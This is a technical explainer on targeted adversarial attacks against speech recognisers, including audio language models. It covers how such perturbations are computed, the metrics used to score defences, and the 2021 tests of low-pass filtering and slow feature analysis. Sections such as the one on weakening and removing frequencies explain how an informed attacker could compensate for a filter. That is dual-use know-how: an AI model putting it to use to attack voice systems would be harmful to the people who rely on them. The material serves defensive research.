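# Slow feature analysis and low-pass filtering as defences against targeted adversarial attacks on speech recognition

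## Targeted attacks on speech recognisers and how a defence is scored

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, and voice assistants, captioning services and dictation software all depend on one. Since 2018, researchers have known how to make modern recognisers output a sentence that an attacker has chosen. The attacker adds a small, computed disturbance, called a perturbation, to a recording. A listener still hears the original sentence, perhaps with some hiss. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example, and they call the attack targeted because the attacker wants one particular text, not just any mistake.

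One proposed defence removes the fast-changing parts of the audio before recognition. In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021) tried low-pass filtering and slow feature analysis, separately and together. A low-pass filter keeps frequencies below a cut-off and weakens or removes those above it. Slow feature analysis is an unsupervised method that finds the functions of a signal whose output changes most slowly over time. They chose this approach because of the observation that perturbations often lie at high frequencies, where human hearing is worse at telling neighbouring sounds apart. An evaluation of the defence needs to measure whether it stops targeted attacks and how much it reduces accuracy on clean speech.

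### From waveform to text

A digital recording sampled at 16 kHz, a common rate in speech recognition, stores each second of sound as 16,000 measurements. A tone needs more than two measurements per cycle, or it becomes indistinguishable from a lower-frequency one. The recording can therefore represent frequencies from 0 up to half the sampling rate, or 8 kHz, and a low-pass filter with a cut-off at 7 kHz acts on the top eighth of that range.

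Many recognisers first reduce this list to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. The software cuts the waveform into short frames and uses a Fourier transform to compute the strength of each frequency in every frame, discarding the phase. It then adds up the energy in bands spaced on the mel scale, which roughly follows human pitch perception, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Finally, it takes logarithms and applies a cosine transform, which summarises the shape of the spectrum in a few numbers. The recogniser in the 2021 experiment kept 13 of these per frame and added their first and second derivatives over time, giving 39 numbers per frame. Other systems stop at the logarithm of the spectrum, and some, such as the widely used wav2vec 2.0, learn their own features from the raw waveform.

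In a hybrid recogniser, a neural network takes these features and estimates the probability of each speech sound in each frame. The recogniser then uses a hidden Markov model, which encodes pronunciations and likely word sequences, to find the most probable path through those estimates and output the corresponding words. Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that much of the attack literature uses, works this way.

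An end-to-end recogniser replaces the separate parts with one network that goes from audio to characters or word pieces. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked a recogniser of this type, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. It splits the sound into 50 frames per second and outputs, for each frame, a probability for every letter, the space and a special blank. To get from frames to text, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks, so that "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". Many frame sequences reduce to the same phrase. The probability of a phrase p is the sum, over all the sequences that reduce to it, of the product of their frame probabilities, and the training loss is

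CTC loss = −log Pr(p | x).

The letters stand for connectionist temporal classification, the name of the method. An attacker can use this loss as readily as a developer can.

### What a targeted attack computes

Write f for the recogniser, x for the recording and y = f(x) for its transcript. The attacker chooses a different text ŷ and looks for a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) = ŷ,

with δ small enough for a listener to miss or ignore. An untargeted attack asks only for a wrong transcript. That is much easier, as Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, point out, since gibberish will do.

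Most targeted attacks fit one template, which Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, write as a sum of two losses:

minimise ℓ_text(f(x + δ), ŷ) + c · ℓ_size(x, δ), often with the extra condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first term falls as the output approaches the target text. The second grows with the energy or audibility of the perturbation, and the weight c sets how much it counts relative to the first. Attackers usually start with a small c, to find any perturbation that works, and raise it later to make that perturbation quieter. The size of the perturbation cannot exceed the bound ε.

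A white-box attacker, who knows the recogniser's parameters, carries out the minimisation as in ordinary training, but keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the recording instead. This requires derivatives all the way back to the waveform. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) worked them out for each step of feature extraction (framing, Fourier transform, magnitude and logarithm), so preprocessing does not in itself prevent the attack.

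### The attacks of 2018 and 2019

Most tests of defences still draw on three techniques from the early literature. The simplest is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, takes a small step that lowers the loss towards the target text, and, if δ now exceeds ε, moves it back to the nearest permitted value. The attacker repeats this, often hundreds of times. The repetition matters for speech because, as Carlini and Wagner found, a single large step, which is enough against many image classifiers, lowers the loss at first and then stalls well short of the target. In a hybrid recogniser, the same words can occupy the frames in many ways, so the attacker uses forced alignment, an algorithm that picks the timing of the target text that best fits the existing audio, and runs gradient descent towards that alignment.

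Carlini and Wagner built their 2018 attack on the CTC loss plus the squared size of δ, under a ceiling on loudness that they lowered each time the attack succeeded, until no solution remained. They took 100 recordings from the Common Voice collection, assigned ten wrong target phrases to each, and reached every target exactly. To express how loud the perturbation was, they compared peak amplitudes in decibels:

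dBx(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x), where dB(x) = max over i of 20 · log₁₀(xᵢ).

A more negative value means a quieter perturbation. The mean was −31 dB, which puts the perturbation's peak at about one thirty-fifth of the speech's peak. Each extra character in the target made the perturbation roughly 0.1 dB louder. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card of the time.

The third technique hides the perturbation below the human hearing threshold. A loud tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking that MP3 compression also exploits, so even a fairly strong perturbation can go unheard. Schönherr and colleagues computed the threshold for every moment and frequency of a recording and scaled the gradient to direct changes to where they could stay below it. Their attacks on Kaldi succeeded in up to 98% of cases, and none of their listeners could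 make out the hidden text. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) first finds a small perturbation using Carlini and Wagner's approach, then drops the amplitude ceiling and penalises only the part above the masking threshold. All 1,000 of its attacks on Lingvo, an end-to-end recogniser, produced the target sentence. Listeners who heard one clip at a time reported background noise in 23% of these examples and 19% of clean recordings, a difference within chance, compared with 66% of examples from the 2018 attack. The difference was easier to hear when the clips were played side by side, and people then picked the clean version as more natural 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

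### Recognisers attacked in 2025 and 2026

Newer recognisers are also vulnerable, though the recent evidence for *targeted* attacks is patchier than the general alarm suggests. The clearest case is wav2vec 2.0, which Protopopov (2026) attacked in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* by playing audio through a portable loudspeaker and recording it with a laptop microphone. The best attack produced the exact target in four of ten playbacks, with a word error rate of 9% against the target. It took 11.5 hours to compute and still sounded like noise. The optimisation used more than 700 simulated rooms, along with a band-pass filter from 50 to 8,000 Hz that modelled the loudspeaker and microphone.

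Audio language models, which take speech as input and answer in text, are vulnerable too. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a single perturbation for each target phrase, such as "Unlock the door", that works on recordings it was not fitted to. Success rates, averaged across datasets, ranged from 72.8% to 92.6% depending on the phrase, while random noise did not trigger the phrases.

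The 2025 and 2026 work on Whisper, OpenAI's open-source recogniser, tends to study cruder goals than a chosen full sentence. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) concerns attacks that suppress the transcript, for instance with a sound snippet that makes the model end its output too early. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes Whisper as still highly vulnerable and notes a shift from perturbations computed for one recording to universal prefixes and triggers that mute or manipulate the output. In 2022, Olivier and Raj tested a full sentence directly. They made Whisper write "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for between 9 and 17 of 17 recordings, depending on the model, and for 14 with the largest.

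Attacks on commercial services are harder to judge. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tested perturbations trained towards "open the door" on four commercial speech services. They did well on some and poorly on others, by a score that does not require an exact match with the target. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) caution that each generation of architecture has its own decoding mechanism and that vulnerabilities do not necessarily transfer from one to the next. The same caution applies to defences, which researchers have often tested on small or old systems.

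### Unaware and informed attackers

An attacker who knows the recogniser may not know the defence. Let g be the defence, say a low-pass filter, so that the deployed system computes f(g(x + δ)). An unaware, or non-adaptive, attacker ignores g and solves f(x + δ) = ŷ for δ. An informed, or adaptive, attacker solves f(g(x + δ)) = ŷ.

The first equation does not constrain the second. The attacker makes the perturbation as small as possible, so it only just works, and almost any later change to the audio may undo it. Carlini and Wagner found that a little random noise, too weak to disturb normal recordings, destroyed the target transcript in their own examples. When they included the noise in the optimisation, the attack survived, but the perturbation was about 10 dB louder than in the original attack. Surviving MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 dB over the original.

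Qin and colleagues tested a closer parallel to filtering, because room reverberation is a convolution, the same mathematical operation as a linear filter. In simulated rooms, attacks computed without any room succeeded 0% of the time, so testing only these attacks would have made reverberation look like a perfect defence. Attacks computed over a random sample of rooms succeeded in 63 to 65% of cases in test rooms the attacker had never seen, but they were much easier to hear.

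A test with an attacker unaware of the defence can show that existing attack files stop working, but not that attacks on the defended system are impossible or even difficult. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. They add that an attacker with no limit on δ always wins, since the attacker can replace the recording with the spoken command. A test with an informed attacker can measure how often the attack succeeds and how much perturbation it needs.

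Informed attacks may also fail simply because the optimiser is poor. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues found that an informed attack on their detector did little harm when the optimiser shrank δ from the start, but defeated the detector when δ stayed loud for the first 500 steps. Even so, experiments in which the attacker knows about the filter provide stronger evidence than the 2021 experiment, which left adaptive attacks to future work.

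### Two measures of loudness

If the price of an attack is extra perturbation, the unit matters. The dBx figure compares two peaks and ignores everything between them. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio, SNRseg, cuts the recording into K short segments (16 milliseconds in *DOMPTEUR*) and averages the energy ratio over them:

SNRseg = (10 / K) · Σₖ log₁₀(energy of x in segment k / energy of δ in segment k).

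A higher SNRseg means less perturbation, and a negative value means the perturbation is stronger than the speech when averaged over segments. Quiet passages count as much as loud ones, so a steady hiss scores worse on SNRseg than on dBx.

The two measures can differ on which attack is quieter. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, *DistriBlock* reports a mean dBx of −50.9 dB for a German wav2vec recogniser and −31.4 dB for a Mandarin one, in the sign convention used here. The German perturbations are far quieter by peak but slightly noisier by SNRseg, at 20.6 dB against 22.2 dB. Neither measure captures what a person hears, which is why hearing-threshold attacks can use a larger δ and why some studies add listening tests.

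### Word error rate, and against which text

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate, WER. One counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), by the shortest route from the reference text to the output, and divides by the number of words N in the reference:

WER = 100 · (S + D + I) / N.

The transcript of an attacked recording can be scored against two references, the words the speaker said and the words the attacker wanted. In an example from Pizarro and colleagues' 2021 work with spoken digits, the speaker said "five seven", the attacker's target was "eight six five", and the recogniser wrote "five five" after filtering. Against the target, "eight" is missing, "six" has become "five" and the last word is right, which makes two errors in three words, or 67%. Against the true text, there is one substitution in two words, or 50%, so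 half of the speaker's words are still wrong even though the attack failed.

The other rows of the table are hypothetical outputs for the same recording:

| Recogniser's output | WER against the target | WER against the true text |
|---|---|---|
| eight six five | 0% | 150% |
| five five | 67% | 50% |
| five seven | 100% | 0% |
| (nothing) | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows have the same score against the target, although one is a perfect transcript and the other is useless. A high WER against the attacker's text means that the attack failed. Whether the recogniser still transcribed the speaker correctly must be measured separately, because a defence that removed all speech would also score very well against the target. A third figure, the WER against the true text on unattacked recordings, is needed to show how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack.

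WER can also exceed 100%, as in the table's first row, because insertions have no upper limit. WER measured against the target typically exceeds 100% when an attack fails on a long recording with a short target. The recogniser then transcribes the original speech, and most of its words count as insertions. Schönherr and colleagues recorded 138% in their strictest setting.

A mean WER doesn't show how many attacks succeeded completely. A mean of 33% against three-word targets could mean that every attack got one word wrong, or that two thirds were perfect and the rest failed completely. The difference matters to someone guarding a voice-controlled lock. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target phrase character for character.

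## What a low-pass filter and slow feature analysis do to a waveform

Pizarro and colleagues apply both transforms to the waveform before the recogniser computes any features, so each transform is a choice of g in f(g(x + δ)). The low-pass filter is the simpler of the two, and much of what slow feature analysis does to speech is easiest to describe as filtering.

### Cut-off, transition band and stop band

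The simplest digital filters replace each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and some of its neighbours, using the same weights throughout the recording. A pure tone keeps its frequency but becomes louder or quieter and shifts slightly in time. The filter's gain at that frequency is the tone's output amplitude divided by its input amplitude. Any recording is a sum of tones, so a curve of the gain from 0 to 8 kHz shows how much of each frequency gets through.

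Smith's *Simplest Lowpass Filter I* describes an ideal low-pass filter as having a gain of 1 from 0 Hz up to the cut-off and 0 above it. According to DSPRelated's *Lowpass Filter Design Specifications*, no filter with a finite number of weights can achieve this. In a practical filter, the gain is close to 1 in the passband, falls across a transition band, and is very small but generally not zero in the stop band. Engineers usually state the stop-band gain in decibels, where −20 dB is a tenth of the amplitude and −60 dB is a thousandth. With more weights, a designer can make the transition band narrower or the stop-band gain lower.

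The cut-off frequency separates the passband from the transition band, but designers define it at different amplitudes. In analogue electronics, it is usually the frequency at which the amplitude has dropped to 0.707 of its original value (−3 dB, or half the power). Conventions for digital filters are looser, and the textbook chapter *Introduction to Digital Filters* lists 99% and 90% of the amplitude among the common choices. A filter with a 7 kHz cut-off may therefore pass a 7 kHz tone almost intact or halve its power.

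Pizarro and colleagues used cut-offs of 7 kHz and 7.5 kHz on speech sampled at 16 kHz. The 7 kHz cut-off keeps seven eighths of the frequency range, and the 7.5 kHz cut-off keeps fifteen sixteenths. The loss is even smaller on the mel scale, where, by the usual formula, everything between 7 and 8 kHz takes up about 5% of the scale, or roughly two bands out of 40.

Those two bands can still raise the error rate of a recogniser trained only on unfiltered speech, even when the filter has removed almost nothing that helps tell words apart. The log energy of a nearly empty band is a large negative number, and because the cosine transform mixes all the bands into every coefficient, two empty bands can shift all 13 coefficients. Training the recogniser on filtered speech avoids this mismatch.

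Filters of this kind are linear, which means that

g(x + δ) = g(x) + g(δ).

A low-pass filter treats speech and perturbation alike, attenuating each component according to its frequency alone. The perturbation comes out exactly as it would if there were no speech. If the attacker puts a component at 3 kHz, it passes through a low-pass filter with a 7 kHz cutoff at full strength.

### The objective of slow feature analysis

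Slow feature analysis, or SFA, comes from research on vision. When a striped shirt moves past a single receptor in the eye, the light falling on that receptor flickers, even though the shirt stays the same. *Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) presented an algorithm that learns functions whose output is unaffected by the flicker. In the paper's simulations, a network built from such functions learned to represent simple one-dimensional objects regardless of their position, size or rotation, whichever of these varied during training.

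Objects around us change over seconds, while raw sensory signals change much faster, so *Slow Feature Analysis* (Wiskott, 2003) assumes that a slowly changing function of those signals probably reflects the objects. Speech has a similar gap between time scales, since a speaker produces a few words per second while the air pressure at the microphone changes direction hundreds or thousands of times.

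Formally, the input is a vector x(t) that changes over time. The algorithm seeks functions g₁, g₂ and so on, with outputs yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(x(t)), that

minimise Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩

subject to

⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0, ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1, and ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for every i < j.

The angle brackets mean an average over time, and the dot means the time derivative, which in sampled audio is the difference between one value and the next. Δ measures slowness, with a smaller Δ meaning a slower signal.

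Without constraints, the problem has a useless solution, a constant output with Δ = 0. Lowering the volume would reduce Δ too, since halving the amplitude divides Δ by four, but the signal would not vary any more slowly. Requiring unit variance rules out both. Berkes and Wiskott (2003), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, note that one could instead drop this constraint and divide Δ by the variance, which is more convenient when working by hand. They describe the zero-mean constraint as a convenience. When the mean is zero, the variance is the average square, and the other two constraints take a simple form.

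The third constraint, that outputs must not correlate, matters only when there is more than one output. It prevents the second output from duplicating the first and orders the outputs from slowest to fastest. Pizarro and colleagues kept only the slowest output to replace the waveform, so this constraint has no effect in their defence.

The algorithm also needs a limit on which functions it may use. Wiskott showed that if the output does not have to depend on the input, the slowest signal that satisfies the constraints is half a cycle of a cosine, stretched over the whole recording. A sufficiently flexible g could come close to that curve for any recording, and the output would then contain no speech. Researchers therefore restrict g to a small family of functions, typically polynomials of degree two.

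In the standard version g is also instantaneous, so the output at time t depends only on the input at time t. The algorithm therefore cannot smooth the signal over time and has to find something slow that is already present in it. *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a project page from the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, calls low-pass filtering a "cheap but useless" way to achieve slowness. On speech, however, the first step of the procedure makes low-pass filtering possible again.

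### The five steps on speech

A waveform gives slow feature analysis one number at each instant, whereas a video frame gives it many. An instantaneous function of a single number can rescale or distort the waveform but cannot compare it with earlier samples. *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis* (Wiskott, 2003) therefore uses a short window of neighbouring samples as the input vector. Pizarro and colleagues do the same with the smallest possible window, and their procedure has five steps.

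1. Pair each sample x₀ with its neighbour x₁. At 16 kHz the two are 1/16,000 of a second apart.
2. Expand each pair into five numbers, [x₀, x₁, x₀², x₀x₁, x₁²]. A weighted sum of these can represent any polynomial of degree two in the two samples, apart from a constant. For the pair 0.3 and 0.2, the expansion is [0.3, 0.2, 0.09, 0.06, 0.04].
3. Whiten the result. This means subtracting the mean of each number over the recording, then rotating and rescaling the five signals so that each has variance 1 and no two of them correlate.
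4. Take differences, subtracting each whitened vector from the one that follows it.
5. Compute the 5 × 5 matrix of average products of these differences, and find its eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The entries of this eigenvector are the weights with which to add up the five whitened signals, and the sum is the output.

After whitening, any set of weights whose squares add up to 1 gives an output with zero mean and unit variance, as the constraints require. The last step therefore only has to find the direction in which the differences are smallest, which is the eigenvector in step 5. Its eigenvalue equals the Δ of the output.

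A longer window would allow more elaborate functions, but the expanded input grows quickly. A window of n samples expands into n + n(n + 1)/2 numbers, which is 5 for two samples and 65 for ten. A 25-millisecond frame, a common length in speech recognition, has 400 samples. These would expand into more than 80,000 numbers, and the matrix in step 5 would have over six billion entries. Wiskott says this growth is probably the method's most severe limitation.

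SFA can work well with short windows when the signal suits it. Wiskott generated a chaotic series by repeatedly applying a simple formula, the logistic map, while slowly varying one of its parameters. From windows of three samples, SFA recovered the parameter's hidden curve with a correlation of 0.997. *A brief introduction to Slow Feature Analysis* (Hlynsson, 2017) gives a similar demonstration with the software library that Pizarro and colleagues used. There, SFA recovers a slow curve from 300 points of a chaotic series, using windows of four samples and cubic terms.

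Wiskott also gives a reason to expect some protection against noise. Small but fast noise changes a lot from one sample to the next relative to its size, so after whitening and differencing it has a large eigenvalue, and the algorithm discards it. The tests only partly support this. Adding 10% white noise lowered the correlation with the hidden curve from 0.997 to 0.70 in the logistic series, but only from 0.96 to 0.94 in a second chaotic series built from a different formula. An adversarial perturbation also differs from white noise because the attacker can choose how fast it changes.

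### The linear part worked by hand

A simpler version of the algorithm leaves out the squares and the product and combines only x₀ and x₁. Its result then depends only on how similar nearby samples are. Let r₀ be the average of a sample times itself, r₁ the average of a sample times the next one, and r₂ the average of a sample times the one after that. Neighbouring samples in 16 kHz speech are usually close in value, so illustrative values are r₀ = 1, r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.7.

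Both members of the pair contain nearly the same samples, so they have the same variance. This symmetry leaves only two possible eigenvectors, which give the sum x₀ + x₁ and the difference x₀ − x₁.

Take the sum first. From one step to the next it goes from x(t) + x(t−1) to x(t+1) + x(t), a change of x(t+1) − x(t−1). The average square of that change is 2(r₀ − r₂), and the variance of the sum is 2(r₀ + r₁). Dividing one by the other gives

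Δ(sum) = (r₀ − r₂) / (r₀ + r₁) = 0.3 / 1.9 ≈ 0.16.

The difference changes by x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1) at each step, and the same procedure gives

Δ(difference) = (3r₀ − 4r₁ + r₂) / (r₀ − r₁) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.0.

The sum is much slower, so the algorithm selects it. Apart from scale, the output is the average of each pair of neighbouring samples.

The particular numbers do not matter. With r₀ = 1, the difference could be the slower of the two only if 1 + r₂ were less than 2r₁². No recording of reasonable length can meet that condition, because some combination of three successive samples would then have a negative variance. Linear SFA on pairs of samples therefore gives the same result for speech, music and pure hiss, whether it is fitted once or afresh for every recording.

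Averaging two neighbouring samples is the standard textbook example of a low-pass filter. Smith (2007), in *Introduction to Digital Filters with Audio Applications*, derives the gain of the sum, and halving it gives the gain of the average. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the gain of the average is |cos(πf/16000)|, where f is the frequency in hertz.

| Frequency | Gain of the two-sample average | In decibels | Gain of an ideal 7 kHz low-pass filter |
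|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 0.98 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 kHz | 0.92 | −0.7 | 1 |
| 4 kHz | 0.71 | −3.0 | 1 |
| 6 kHz | 0.38 | −8.3 | 1 |
| 7 kHz | 0.20 | −14.2 | 1 (the cut-off) |
| 7.5 kHz | 0.10 | −20.2 | 0 |
| 8 kHz | 0 | complete removal | 0 |

Unlike the ideal filter, the average has no flat passband and no real stop band. Its response falls gradually to a single zero at 8 kHz, with a half-power cut-off at 4 kHz. It passes more than the ideal filter above 7 kHz and removes more below, including from consonants such as "s", which have much of their energy above 4 kHz.

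Averaging lowers the example waveform's Δ by only about a fifth from its unprocessed value of 2(r₀ − r₁)/r₀ = 0.20. Wiskott and Sejnowski's index η converts Δ into the number of oscillations of a sine wave with the same slowness. By that index, the waveform is equivalent to a tone of about 1,140 Hz before averaging and about 1,010 Hz after it. The output is slower than the input, but it is still an ordinary audio signal that varies much faster than words or syllables do.

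SFA also changes the volume, because it fixes the variance at 1, and may turn the waveform upside down, because it leaves the sign arbitrary. Neither change harms most recognisers. Turning a waveform upside down does not change the strength of any frequency, and changing the volume adds the same constant to every log energy, which affects only the first cepstral coefficient.

### What the quadratic terms can change

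The squares and the product make possible a quite different kind of output. Take a pure tone with amplitude a, whose phase advances by ω = 2πf/16000 from one sample to the next. Then, at every moment,

x₀² + x₁² − 2cos(ω)·x₀x₁ = a² sin²(ω).

The right-hand side no longer contains the oscillation, so the combination is constant when the amplitude is fixed and rises and falls with the amplitude when it varies slowly. For a sound in which one frequency dominates, the slowest quadratic function of two samples therefore measures loudness and discards the waveform.

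Berkes and Wiskott found a similar result in vision when they trained quadratic SFA on pairs of consecutive frames from 250,000 frames of moving natural images. Of the 100 slowest functions, 98 responded to edge-like patterns of light and dark largely regardless of the exact position of the stripes. The classical model of such a response adds the squares of two filter outputs a quarter of a cycle apart, which works because sin² + cos² = 1. The combination of x₀ and x₁ above applies the same method to sound.

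The quadratic terms are often much smaller than the linear ones, because audio software commonly stores samples as numbers between −1 and 1, and the square of 0.05 is only 0.0025. Whitening removes this disadvantage by scaling every component to variance 1, so slow feature analysis then selects features only by how slowly they vary.

Pizarro and colleagues do not report the weights that the algorithm learned, so one has to infer from the mathematics whether their defence produced a linear output, a quadratic one or a mixture. A mixture is unlikely. If every pattern in a signal is as common as the same pattern with its sign flipped, the average product of a linear term and a quadratic term is zero. The matrices in steps 3 and 5 then split into a linear block and a quadratic block, and the slowest output comes entirely from one of them. Speech waveforms are somewhat asymmetric, so some mixing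 is possible, mainly when the slowest outputs of the two blocks are almost equally slow.

For steady noise, the linear block gives the slower output. In normally distributed noise with the same r₀, r₁ and r₂ as before, the best quadratic combination has a Δ of about 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the average of two samples. Changes in loudness lower the quadratic combination's Δ, because they add to the variance of its output but little to its rate of change. When the loudness varies very strongly, this Δ falls towards 0.15, roughly level with the average. Speech varies a lot in loudness, and its vowels are more like tones than noise. Both favour the quadratic combination, so theory alone doesn't settle which output is slower for speech.

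The length of the window may matter too. In *How slow is slow?*, Konen and Koch (2009) ran quadratic SFA on a chaotic series whose hidden parameter combined a fast oscillation with one about ten times slower.

In Konen and Koch's tests with windows of five samples, the output never came close to the slower oscillation. With windows of 30 samples, it came close at nearly every setting they list. They suggest that the algorithm misses the slow component in a short window because it looks almost constant there. They tested chaotic series rather than speech, but a window of two samples is shorter than any they tried, and one cycle of a 100 Hz voice spans 160 samples.

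In the 2021 experiment by Pizarro and colleagues, the SFA output most likely stayed close to the waveform, with SFA acting mostly as the two-sample average. The best evidence is that the recogniser they trained only on SFA output could still transcribe unprocessed recordings. That would be very surprising if its training data had consisted of loudness curves, which lack the frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another.

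They also do not report whether they fitted the weights once on training data or refitted them for each recording. Hlynsson's demonstration fits the weights to the same series that it then transforms, so refitting would be a natural way to use the library. The choice does not matter for the linear part. But if the two blocks are nearly tied, refitting could produce a filtered waveform for one recording and something closer to a loudness curve for the next, and the perturbation itself could change which of the two results.

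Any weight on the quadratic terms would also change what happens to the perturbation. Squaring an attacked sample gives

(x + δ)² = x² + 2xδ + δ²,

so speech and perturbation no longer pass through separately. Products of tones create new tones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. Two perturbation components at 7,000 and 7,300 Hz, for example, would produce one at 300 Hz, in the middle of the range that carries speech. A low-pass filter with a cut-off below 7 kHz would prevent this if it came before SFA, but it could not undo the damage if it came after.

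### Weakening a frequency and removing it

An attacker who knows a filter's gain can compensate for it at any frequency the filter weakens but does not remove. For a component to reach the recogniser with amplitude A, the attacker supplies it with amplitude A divided by the gain. Against the two-sample average, the component must be 2% larger at 1 kHz, 41% larger at 4 kHz, and about five times as large at 7 kHz, an increase of 14 dB. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the speech. Even if all of that energy were at 7 kHz, the compensated perturbation would reach about −17 dB, still well below the speech.

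If a filter's gain is exactly zero at some frequency, a component at that frequency cannot get through, however large its amplitude. The two-sample average has zero gain only at 8 kHz, whereas an ideal 7 kHz filter has zero gain across the top eighth of the range. A practical filter falls in between, and its effect depends on its stop-band gain. If that gain is −60 dB, the same −31 dB component would have to be raised to +29 dB to compensate, which is far louder than the speech and probably beyond what the recording format can store, so for most purposes the filter removes it. If the gain is −20 dB, the component would need to be raised only to −11 dB. Pizarro and colleagues state neither the type of their filter nor its stop-band gain, so we cannot tell from their cut-off frequencies alone which case applies.

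Removing high frequencies also leaves the attacker free to alter the lower ones. A second of audio at 16 kHz contains 16,000 adjustable numbers, and an ideal 7 kHz low-pass filter leaves the attacker about 14,000 independent ways to change the recogniser's input. A typical recogniser reduces that second to 100 frames of 13 coefficients each, or 1,300 numbers, before adding their derivatives. The attacker can therefore make about ten independent adjustments per coefficient, all at frequencies the filter leaves unchanged.

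## The 2021 experiment with slow feature analysis and a 7 kHz low-pass filter

In the 2021 experiment by Pizarro and colleagues, the attacker did not know about either transform, and so had no reason to keep the perturbation within the frequencies that the low-pass filter passes. The results therefore measure how well the two transforms break attacks built for a recogniser without them.

### The recogniser and its five versions

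The recordings came from TIDIGITS, a collection of about 8,000 spoken digit strings. The recogniser has to tell apart only eleven words: the digits 1 to 9, plus "oh" and "zero" for 0.

The recogniser was a small hybrid of a neural network and a hidden Markov model. The network took the 39 numbers describing each frame, passed them through two hidden layers of 100 units, and gave a probability for each of the Markov model's 95 states, which represent successive parts of words. A network of this size has about 24,000 weights, whereas current recognisers have millions or billions. Training took three passes through the data, followed by five passes of Viterbi training, in which the recogniser re-estimates which state each frame belongs to and is trained on the revised labels.

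Pizarro and colleagues trained five versions of this system that differed only in their training audio. The baseline learned from the original recordings. One version learned only from the output of slow feature analysis (SFA), one only from low-passed audio, and one from audio that had gone through both transforms. The fifth, mixed version learned from both the original recordings and the SFA output. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

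The paper uses a single low-pass filter, with a cut-off at 7 kHz and a stop band that starts at 7.5 kHz. Pizarro and colleagues support this choice with hearing research by Baer and others, in which some listeners understood speech in noise better as the cut-off rose, up to 7.5 kHz. A cut-off in this region should therefore remove little that a person needs to understand speech.

### The attacks

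For each attack, they drew a random target of one to five digits. They aligned the target with the recording using the Montreal forced aligner, then ran projected gradient descent towards that alignment. They computed separate attacks for every network, with full access to its weights, so no network had the advantage of facing attacks designed for another.

They then measured the word error rate (WER) on 1,000 clean recordings against the true text and on 1,000 attacked recordings against the attacker's target.

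These are the results with the filters switched off at test time. Figures after ± are standard deviations over the five runs, in percentage points, and W is a test statistic explained below.

| Version, filter off at test time | Clean: WER against the true text | W | Attacked: WER against the target | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79% ± 0.13 | – | 10.46% ± 2.52 | – |
| Mixed (original and SFA) | 1.01% ± 0.09 | 16 | 11.86% ± 1.59 | 21 |
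| SFA | 2.71% ± 0.71 | 15 | 12.66% ± 1.83 | 21 |
| Low-pass | 1.07% ± 0.12 | 16.5 | 11.78% ± 1.56 | 23 |
| SFA and low-pass | 2.62% ± 0.58 | 15 | 9.99% ± 1.18 | 27 |

Every version is about as easy to attack as the baseline. Training a network on slower audio does not by itself make it rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change.

The results are very different when the test audio passes through the same transform used in the network's training. The baseline has no transform, so its figures are unchanged.

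| Version, filter on at test time | Clean: WER against the true text | W | Attacked: WER against the target | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79% ± 0.13 | – | 10.46% ± 2.52 | – |
| Mixed (original and SFA) | 2.76% ± 0.18 | 15 | 48.01% ± 3.64 | 15 |
| SFA | 2.28% ± 0.12 | 15 | 43.50% ± 7.04 | 15 |
| Low-pass | 0.80% ± 0.14 | 27.5 | 44.32% ± 2.67 | 15 |
| SFA and low-pass | 2.21% ± 0.24 | 15 | 94.14% ± 3.67 | 15 |

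With either transform alone, the recogniser's output differs from the attacker's target by about 45%, and with both it differs by 94%. On clean audio, the low-pass filter alone barely changes accuracy, but SFA nearly triples the error rate, with or without the filter. In a test set of 3,000 spoken digits, a rise from 0.79% to 2.28% would mean about 68 wrong digits instead of 24.

### The rank-sum test

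Because each version had only five runs, Pizarro and colleagues compared each with the baseline using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which depends only on the order of the results. The ten error rates (five from the baseline and five from the other version) are ranked from 1 to 10, and W is the sum of the ranks in one of the two groups.

The smallest possible total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, which occurs only if every run of one version has lower error than every run of the other. If the two versions do not differ, the expected total is 27.5, half the sum of all ten ranks. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranks into two groups of five, so the probability of a result as extreme as 15 by chance, in either direction, is 2/252, or 0.8%. The probability is 3.2% for 17 and 5.6% for 18, so a low total must be 17 or less to be significant at the usual 5% level.

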